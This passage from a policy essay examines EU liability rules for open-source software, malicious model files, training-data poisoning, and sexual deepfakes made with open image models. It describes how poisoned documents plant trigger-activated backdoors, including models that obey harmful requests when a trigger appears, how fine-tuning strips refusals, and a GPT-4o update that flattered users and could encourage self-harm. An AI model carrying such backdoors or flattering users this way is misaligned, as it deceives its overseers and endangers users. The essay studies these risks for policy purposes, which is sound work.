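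An invented example shows how the two laws work together. Mara, a volunteer, writes a free library that reads messages sent over the internet. In 2028, a company uses it in an electric heater that owners control by phone. The library doesn't check one of the numbers in a message, so an attacker can override the heater's temperature limit.

Mara has no obligations under either law because she made no money from the library. Accepting a few donations wouldn't change that. If a foundation supports the library, it may be a steward, and would then need a security policy and might have to report the attack. Neither Mara nor the foundation has to pay for injuries.

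The heater company must examine the library before using it and keep reviewing it afterwards. If one of its engineers notices that the check is missing before any attacker does, the company must tell Mara, give her any patch it has written, and send its customers an update. Continuing to sell unpatched heaters after learning of the flaw would break the Cyber Resilience Act, even if nobody ever attacked one.

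Suppose an attacker finds the flaw first and overheats a heater belonging to Jonas, a customer. The heater burns his hand, destroys his sofa and damages his neighbour's flat. Once the company learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to send the early warning. It must also tell its other customers how to protect themselves, which may just mean unplugging the heater.

Jonas can claim compensation from the company for his hand and his sofa. His neighbour can claim too, although she never bought a heater. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. If the heater was defective because the company failed to provide a security update, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the heater was safe when it left the factory. A court may reduce Jonas's compensation if he carelessly ignored an update, but it can't reduce his neighbour's on that ground, because she had no update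 to install.

After paying, the company can't use the directive to recover the money from Mara. It might have a claim against a firm that sold it a defective component. If the company is based outside the EU, Jonas can normally claim compensation from the business that imported the heater, so he doesn't need to sue there.

Suppose a breach would cost the heater company 25 thousand dollars in lost business and cost other people 375 thousand. By the formula from the first section, the company spends 4 thousand on security if it counts only its own loss. If it must cover the full 400 thousand, it spends 19 thousand, and the chance of a breach falls from one in five to one in twenty.

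In practice the company will expect to pay less than the full 400 thousand, because some victims won't sue and others won't be able to show what caused the fire. Insurance may also weaken its incentive to be careful, unless the insurer charges careless companies more.

### Will companies pass the work back to volunteers?

The heater company could spend all of its 19 thousand dollars on its own engineers and give Mara nothing. If fifty companies use her library, each may pay to test the same code, even though one shared audit would work better. The law gives all fifty a reason to want a safe library, but it doesn't end free riding.

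They may also send Mara fifty questionnaires, because every manufacturer needs evidence that its components are safe, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the person who wrote them. She can refuse to answer, since the duty to check belongs to the companies, but that isn't much protection for a maintainer who is already tired and feels responsible for the people using their code. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, could also have ignored the strangers who pressed him to hand over control, but he didn't.

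The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which someone checks an open-source project once and issues an attestation that every manufacturer can use, so one review would replace fifty questionnaires. A manufacturer, a user or a government can pay for the check, so the maintainer doesn't have to. However, Fermigier wrote in September 2026 that no such programme existed yet, and he listed who pays maintainers as an open question.

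Mara could instead charge for optional advice or support. Under the Commission's guidance, this would not make her the manufacturer of the free library. She is in a better bargaining position than maintainers were before the Act, because companies now need something from her by a fixed date. Requiring companies to contribute to the projects they rely on would be better still, but somebody would have to decide how much each project deserves, and the companies would probably lobby hard over the amounts.

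Another objection is that fear of liability will stop people from contributing, as Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements* warns. Developers raised this concern when the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. The final Act and the guidance exempt individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises, so most volunteers have little to fear. A programmer who sells a small app alone faces more risk, because they count as a manufacturer and may need to do much of the same paperwork as a large company with a legal department. The smallest businesses can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to send the report.

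Companies also have trouble knowing how to comply. In September there was still no official technical standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. The European Commission announced the first supporting standard on 18 November, in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers won't have long to adapt to the rest, and if they run short of time, they will be more tempted to push their questions onto volunteers.

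### Which duties open models escape

The AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A developer must normally:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

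Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that those outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still obey copyright law and publish the training summary. Released weights reveal very little about the training data, so exempting developers from the summary would be hard to justify.

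To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Many models described as open do not qualify. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives two examples of terms that disqualify a licence. One limits the model to research or non-commercial use, and the other requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users.

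None of these exemptions applies to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission while developing such a model and take steps to make it safe and secure, even if it will release the model openly. These steps include testing the model, reducing the risks that the tests reveal, and reporting serious incidents.

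It makes sense to treat these models differently. The exemption rewards openness because published information helps researchers and companies that want to build on a model. But publishing the weights of a model that can help attack a power grid doesn't make an attack less likely, and the documentation doesn't help the people who lose electricity. The Act's preamble also notes that safety measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. The developer can't recall the copies, so the authorities need to know about the model before it is released.

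The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is crude, because a smaller model with specialised training could be more dangerous in one area than a larger general model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must first find out that the model is dangerous, and the developer may have been exempt from keeping the documentation that would help it do so.

### When nobody has sold a product

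The chain from Jonas to the heater company depends on someone having sold a product. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals, and uses it to imitate a woman's voice and trick her father into sending money. The criminal has committed fraud, but the father may never find out who did it.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help the victim of a criminal who uses an openly released model. The criminal hasn't put anything on the market. The developer may have, if it gave the weights away to attract customers to a paid service, but it is unclear whether a bare file of weights fits the Act's definition of software as "computer code". Even if it does, the Act mainly protects products and their users against attackers, and here the attacker is the user and the model is working as he wants.

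The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the father either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the criminal had used the model to cause a physical injury, the exemption for free software could still block the victim's claim. If the developer had acted commercially, the exemption wouldn't apply, but the victim would have to persuade a court that the model was defective because a user could remove its refusals. The developer would reply that the criminal had changed the model after its release. The victim would also need to know which model the criminal used, which the criminal would have no reason to reveal.

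Victims are better off if the attack goes through a product that someone else sold. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to find the flaw in Mara's library and then overheats the heater, Jonas can claim from the heater company exactly as before. The heater company therefore pays for an attack that the model's developer made easier, and the developer's incentives hardly change.

The AI Act comes closest to dealing with the developer's decision to release the model. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to consider this kind of misuse before release, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so. Developers of smaller open models have no such duty. A user who fine-tunes a model can become responsible for it as its new provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this usually requires more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's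 refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, and a criminal would not comply with a provider's obligations anyway. The EU has also banned "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the ban covers only one kind of misuse.

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so they would not compensate the father. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people sue when someone's fault led an AI system to harm them, but withdrew it in 2025. The father can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law, but he would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care when it gave the model away.

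## Malicious model files: when the model's user is the victim

In March 2026, someone uploaded a file to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, and described it as a small language model. A real model of that kind needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but this file was about 10 kilobytes. Opening it connected the user's computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, counted 108 downloads over three days, during which none of the site's scanners caught the file.

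The person who downloads a malicious model file is its victim, so they want protection from it, just as a company that runs OpenSSL wants protection from Heartbleed.

### Why opening a model can run a program

A model's weights are only numbers, but opening the file that stores them can run malicious code. Most people who build models write in Python, and for years they usually saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and these instructions can call almost any Python function on the computer. They normally put the weights back in the right structure, but an attacker can include instructions that steal passwords as soon as the user opens the file. Security experts have warned about this publicly since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

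Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that lists each block of numbers and its location, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that opens the file copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. The user gets the code that runs the model separately, usually from a well-known library.

Hugging Face credits Nicolas Patry with developing the format. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the company then ordered an outside audit together with EleutherAI, a research group, and Stability AI, which makes image models. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found vague wording in the specification and a missing check that let one file pass as two different formats, and the developers fixed both. The announcement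 doesn't give the price or how much each organisation paid. The auditor's record, Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), lists only EleutherAI as the client and puts the work at two weeks, so the audit was probably cheap for such a widely used format.

A file format is a best-shot job in Varian's sense, because one good format is enough for everybody. Hugging Face had an obvious reason to pay for it, since people would stop downloading models from its site if they were afraid of malware. It also had two advantages in getting people to switch that Log4j's volunteers lacked when they asked people to install a patch. EleutherAI reports that safetensors files load around 100 times faster than pickle files on an ordinary processor, so even people who didn't care about security had a reason to use them. Hugging Face could also build the format into its own popular library, so many users switched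 without having to decide anything.

### How much pickle is left

By April 2026, safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face, and the company had handed ownership of it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that "tens of thousands of models" use it. That would be a small share of the more than two million models on the site, but the phrase is vague and the true number may be much higher.

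Kellas and colleagues give more exact but older figures. In March 2025 they examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) with at least a thousand downloads a month. About 45% still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. The pickle-only repositories together had more than 400 million downloads a month, and included 29 of the hundred most popular. Many publishers who had converted a model to safetensors left the old pickle file in place for people with older software. The publisher loses nothing by leaving it there, and any risk falls on whoever downloads it.

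PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, now protects users by refusing to run any instruction in a pickle file that isn't on a short approved list. But when Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15% contained a model that this protection would block. The maintainers of Flair, a language-processing library, had turned the protection off so that their models would load. One of those models has been downloaded over a million times, and although it is harmless, users have no easy way to know that. As with PHP, people put up with a security risk because removing it would break something that works.

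Safer settings can also have flaws. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested tools advertised as safely loading a complete model, including its structure as well as its weights. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Some were in a setting called "safe mode". Their survey found that such names made people who work with models more likely to trust the setting, which is worrying if the setting is unsafe.

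### What the scanners find

Hugging Face checks every uploaded file with an ordinary virus scanner and examines pickle files for suspicious instructions. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan the models. Protect AI shows its warnings on the site for free and sells automatic blocking, so the free scans also advertise its paid product.

| Who counted | Models checked | What they found |
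|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with something "unsafe/suspicious" |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 145,000 | 41 malicious models, of which 2 were real-world malware |
| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 more malicious models, of which 2 were real-world malware |

The first count is much higher mainly because Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) includes any file that could run code, whatever its author intended. Ali and Case counted only models that did something harmful when opened or run. All of their first 41 were on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the 145,000 models, so about one in 2,600 new uploads there was malicious. Most were probably demonstrations by researchers, since Ali and Case class only two as real-world malware.

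For most users, false alarms are a bigger problem than malware. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight, or about one in 70, were malicious.

This may help to explain why so many programmers use flagged models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had publicly flagged, and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 projects. The most common was a test model that Hugging Face itself had published, but 449 projects used a flagged model for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that anyone had checked where a model came from. A programmer who ignores these warnings will usually be fine, and checking each one takes time, but they will also ignore the occasional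 correct warning.

A scanner can avoid most false alarms by opening each model on an isolated computer and recording what it does. Ali and Case built a tool that works this way, and it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless test models. It takes about 12 seconds for a typical model, which is probably fast enough for a large site. But it can't catch malware that stays inactive during the test, and it missed three of the eight malicious models among the 10,000 models.

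Attackers can also put malware in a script that comes with the model, rather than in the model file. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers instructed users to run the script, which on Windows stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it looked automatically generated. Safetensors doesn't protect against this attack because the malware wasn't in the weights.

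Hugging Face removed the page, which immediately stopped new downloads. Log4j's maintainers have less control over old copies of their software. Removing the page didn't help people who had already run the script, and HiddenLayer advised them to wipe their computers and change their passwords.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A model can be dangerous even if its file contains only numbers. Someone who influences its training can give it a backdoor, which in a model means a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. One way is to poison the training data with documents that teach the behaviour. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish a page.

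Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights, and the larger ones were trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

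The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so ordinary tests could easily miss the backdoor.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also fine-tuned two existing models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The result may not hold for the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data also weakened one of the backdoors they tested, so a backdoor might not survive everything a developer does to a model before release.

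Poisoned web pages threaten both hosted and open-weight models, but open-weight models have another weakness because they often pass through several hands. One company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a stranger compresses the result to run on a laptop and uploads it again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that any of them could add a backdoor, and that it is then harder to work out who is responsible. Even if someone finds the backdoor and releases a clean version, it protects only the users who replace their copies.

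### Why reading the weights doesn't help much

Programmers write source code so that other people can understand it. If someone adds a secret password to a login program, a line of the code compares what the user typed with that password, and a careful reader can find it. A model with 13 billion parameters consists of 13 billion numbers, with no equivalent line to find. Training spreads what the model has learned across many of these numbers, and a backdoored model's numbers look much like any others. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but they are far from being able to read through a whole model and confirm that nothing is wrong.

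Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing a million per second would take about three million years. Researchers can search more efficiently, and having the weights helps, but if they find nothing, they may still have missed a backdoor.

The argument that many readers make open code safe is therefore weaker for open-weight models. Publishing weights does bring some scrutiny, because outsiders can test a model as much as they like and experiment on its internals. Source code can also hide a backdoor, as XZ Utils showed, but once Andres Freund had found that one, he could show other people the malicious code. Someone who notices a model behaving oddly may be unable to tell whether an attacker planned the behavior or the training went slightly wrong.

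Outsiders could learn more from the training data. Cable and Black suggest that developers train on public data, or in a way that others can verify, so that people can check for backdoors. Even then, 250 poisoned documents would be hard to find. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 600,000 of the largest model's documents was poisoned. A computer could easily pick out gibberish, but a more careful attacker would write normal sentences. An outsider would also have to confirm that the published data produced the published weights. The most direct way is to repeat the training, which few people can afford.

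### What users can see and what they can't

Self-interest has worked fairly well against malicious files. The victims want protection, and Hugging Face loses business if they don't get it. A user can see from a file's name whether it is in the safetensors format, and choosing that format usually has no drawback. An employee who opens a malicious file at work may also harm others by exposing customers' records. But the employee and the company both have plenty to lose, so the precautions they take for their own sake protect customers too.

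Users have just as much reason to avoid a backdoored model, but they can't tell which models have backdoors. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and one spent a million dollars checking its training data. Users can compare the models' test scores but not how well each developer kept out poisoned documents. The careful developer therefore gets few extra downloads, even if every user would have paid a share of the cost. This is the same problem as in the Bank of Canada's model of security spending.

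A well-known developer has some reason to be careful because it has a reputation to protect. That reason is weaker if nobody is likely to discover a backdoor or trace it back to the developer, and it hardly applies to an anonymous account that uploads a modified copy of a model. A bank or government that depends on a model could pay experts to look for backdoors and publish what they find. But every other user of the model would benefit for free, and the bank or government would have trouble judging whether the experts had done a good job.

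## Open image models and sexual deepfakes

A hidden backdoor harms the person who runs the model, so that person wants protection from it. With sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, the person who runs the model gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on the person depicted, who may not know the deepfake exists.

Many of these images come from modified versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Its developers have published the weights since 2022, so anyone can run the models on a home computer, where nobody else sees the results.

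### What researchers have counted

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and works to get them removed. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The whole increase came from videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. The figures imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The AI-generated images made up about 1% of the child abuse images the charity acted on in 2025, and 97% of them showed girls, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

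The counts cover only what the charity's analysts came across. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests this, so the true number could be higher. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child safety non-profit Thorn, also put the share of realistic AI images at about 1% in a sample of online communities of offenders.

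A small share can still do serious harm. Some offenders have trained models on photographs of children who were abused years ago, and those victims, now adults, learn that new images of them keep appearing. Other victims are schoolchildren whose classmates made the images. In the first half of 2026, British children sent in 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made without AI.

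Nobody seems to have measured what share of the images of children comes from open models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders but gives no percentage. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such images, but they rely partly on the foundation's earlier work, so their claim is not really independent evidence.

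The data on adults are better. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos posted on one anonymous forum between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each fully synthetic image and each video.

| Type | Model family | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic images | Stable Diffusion | 42.4% |
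| Fully synthetic images | Flux | 15.3% |
| Videos | Wan | 66.5% |
| Videos | Hunyuan | 7.3% |

All four families include models with published weights. The detector, which can make mistakes, attributed about 58% of these images and 74% of the videos to them. Some of the Wan videos may not have come from downloaded copies, because Wan is also available as a hosted service. The results come from a single forum.

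About 56% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities. Earlier studies found about 5%, but one of the main sites they covered allowed only celebrities as targets, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Even so, people now clearly make these images of acquaintances as well as celebrities.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that by December 2024, the model-sharing site Civitai offered 34,439 modified image models that their uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In a set of about 2,000 models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Not every model counted is for sexual images, and the number of downloads doesn't show how people used them. But one downloaded model can produce any number of images, and the study doesn't cover models that people shared privately.

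### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the version that has caused the most concern. Runway ML, an American company, released it in October 2022. It built on work with a university research group in Munich, and Stability AI, a London company, supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a non-profit's index of more than five billion images on the web. With so many organisations involved, each could blame another when things went wrong. Stability AI later stressed that it hadn't released version 1.5.

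In November 2022 Stability AI published a successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says that it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training images. Meyer's (2022) *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users it had to prevent either images of children or pornography, because a model that allowed both was likely to lead to disaster.

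Many users were angry. Creative Bloq quoted one who wrote that the choice "should be in the hands of the end user". A moderator of a user group told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that users could add sexual content back by fine-tuning the model, and that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both pornography and pictures of children.

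The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the new model worse at drawing them, and other changes made it harder to imitate particular artists. Users complained about these problems too. Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, which still excluded adult content but used a less aggressive filter. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

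This was a reasonable correction if the filter was removing ordinary portraits. But it also shows that developers hear more from their users than from the people a filter might have protected. Users noticed within days what they had lost and knew where to complain. The others weren't customers, and a woman never finds out that her neighbour tried and failed to make a fake image of her.

Many users stayed with the older version or went back to it. Hawkins and colleagues found that in early 2025, more than two years after the filtered version came out, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over three million times a month. Most of them probably had innocent reasons. Of almost 11,000 modified Stable Diffusion models that the researchers examined on Hugging Face and Civitai, only 7.3% clearly depicted real people, and 3.7% had names that advertised sexual content.

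Offenders also kept using version 1.5. In late 2024, Thorn reported that the most popular tools in communities dedicated to child abuse were still models based on that version, which hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. Offenders had no reason to switch to the filtered model, since their old copies worked as well as before. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in an interview for *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

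### Could the developers have prevented it?

The developers could at least have examined the training data before the first release. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported finding more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the LAION index. LAION, a non-profit, took the index down at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, too late for models already trained on the original.

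Google had earlier faced a similar decision about an image model trained partly on a LAION dataset. An audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs, and in 2022 Google decided not to make the model public. Google had other products to sell, so it had less to lose from a delay than a start-up trying to attract users and investors. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said developers had "effectively rushed to market" because the field was so competitive.

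It is harder to say how much a cleaner first release would have achieved. Thorn thinks the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists who modified the model had been equally careful. The example of Wan supports this view. Its developers say they filtered inappropriate content out of the training data, but people added the missing abilities by fine-tuning and used Wan to make two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues found.

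However, offenders' long preference for version 1.5 over its filtered successors suggests that filtering made a difference. The filter probably made misuse harder until other people did the extra training and shared the result. That delay helped the people it protected, but the first release mattered so much because the delay would have helped them more if no unfiltered version of similar quality had already been available.

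### Hosting sites and payment companies

After a model is public, the sites that host it can still make it harder to find. In August 2024, two campaigners contacted some of the organisations behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the model disappeared from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it. The campaign persuaded the developer but hardly reduced the supply, because other sites kept their copies. Somebody must also have put a copy back on Hugging Face, since the three million monthly downloads from there came months after the removal.

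Hosting sites banned some of this material but enforced their rules unevenly. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages but didn't clearly ban models that could make such pictures. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with a picture of a fully clothed actress, and users could then make sexual pictures of her with it.

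Civitai was stricter about sexual images of children. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make realistic images of minors. Child abuse images are illegal in many countries and almost everyone condemns them, so a site that tolerates them risks prosecution and the loss of its business partners. Models of adult women carried much less risk for the site and attracted millions of downloads.

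Civitai earned money by selling memberships and Buzz, a currency users spend to generate images on the site. In early May 2025, it tightened its rules on adult content and real people to satisfy its card payment processor. The changes weren't enough, and on 20 May Civitai announced that the processor was leaving. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) adds that the processor left a day early and that the site planned to take cryptocurrency and bank payments.

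A few days later, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but also said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Another site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also blamed payment processors.

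The payment companies succeeded quickly because Civitai needed the money they processed. Cutting off tips to the people who uploaded the models would probably have changed very little, because most of them didn't need the money. The celebrity models on the site had earned about $1,500 in total tips by the end of 2024, or roughly four cents per model, and one user had uploaded 975 of them.

The uploaders' low costs also made the ban easy to get around. Users put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In early 2026, nearly all the sexual models that forum users shared came from a single archive that keeps models other sites have removed. Cui and colleagues found that the original hosts had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once, and all of these were still available to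 download. The bans probably put off casual users who would search a well-known site and then give up, but there is no good measurement of how many, and the forum was very active eight months later.

Payment companies are also an odd choice to protect the public interest. They lose little by dropping a small website, so they may ban lawful material to avoid trouble. They are unelected, and their decisions are hard to appeal. In October 2025 Civitai opened a separate non-sexual site that accepts cards and said its main site would stay "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). This seems fairly sensible for images of fictional adults, but it also shows that a site can keep its sexual content if it finds another way to get paid.

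Other suppliers have similar power. In May 2025, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed after a company withdrew an essential service. But such companies often earn money from the same trade. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 "nudifier" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them.

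### The law on images and tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the people who make or share them. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five placed duties or penalties on technology companies or the makers of tools. A few recent measures do more than punish individual offenders.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes platforms remove an image within 48 hours of a report | In effect since May 2026 |
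| Arkansas law | Lets the state sue developers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards | Enacted in 2025 |
| Minnesota law | Bars websites and apps from letting people make fake nudes | Passed in May 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill | Makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a generator of child abuse images | Close to passing in March 2026 |

The US federal law also forbids people to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Its 48-hour removal rule is useful, but the victim has to find the image first, and removing it from one platform doesn't affect the model. The Minnesota law covers services, and Ding and colleagues read it as excluding the models behind them. Under that reading, a company that runs a nudifier website would be liable, but the developer of the open-weight model it uses would not.

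The Arkansas law could apply to that developer. It resembles a negligence rule, so a court would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable. A separate question is whether victims themselves should be able to sue the developer.

The European Union's new ban on nudifier systems raises a similar difficulty. The version the European Parliament took into negotiations with national governments covered systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without consent, but excluded systems with effective safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. A hosted service can block such requests and show regulators that the block works, while a developer of open weights can show only that its safeguards worked on the day of release.

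EU countries also differ on whether AI-generated images of child abuse are illegal. A proposed directive would make it a crime throughout the EU to create or share models designed to produce such images, but negotiations were still going on in March 2026.

### Are the offenders to blame?

The people who make the images deserve most of the blame, and the obvious response is for the police to pursue them. In early 2026, British police were arresting nearly a thousand people a month for online sexual offences against children, including many offences that did not involve AI.

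Offenders respond to the risk of getting caught. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen some of their forums warn members against hosted models, or ban people who try to use them, because the provider could record what they do and help to identify them. This suggests that the threat of punishment deters offenders where somebody can monitor them. But it also pushes the more careful ones towards open models, which leave no records with a provider. So even if the offender is to blame, it still matters who made the offence easy to commit and hard to detect.

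Another reply is that hosted systems have also produced many such images. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of women and children and post them on X. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of three million images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. This is over a hundred times as many items as they found in 41 days on the forum they studied, although the estimate includes milder pictures, such as people in bikinis.

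Grok shows that control over a model does little good if the provider doesn't want to use it. xAI could have blocked these requests from the beginning, but it had a commercial reason to offer fewer restrictions than its competitors. After a public outcry, X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, but journalists found that non-subscribers could still use it through the website and the app. According to Ding and colleagues, NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

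Still, Apple had a company to threaten, whereas no such threat could have changed the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on people's computers. The distinction is less clear for nudifier apps, which are hosted but may run on open models. A 2026 report that Ding and colleagues cite found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both removed dozens of the apps after journalists wrote about them. The apps don't show which models they use, so regulators can close an app without learning whose model made the images.

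## gpt-oss and Kimi: what developers did before releasing weights

Stability AI filtered adult images out of its training data only after people had already downloaded an unfiltered version of Stable Diffusion. Developers of large language models face the same timing problem when they release weights. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for misuse. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, that autumn. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training.

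### Why prevention has to come first

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and could encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

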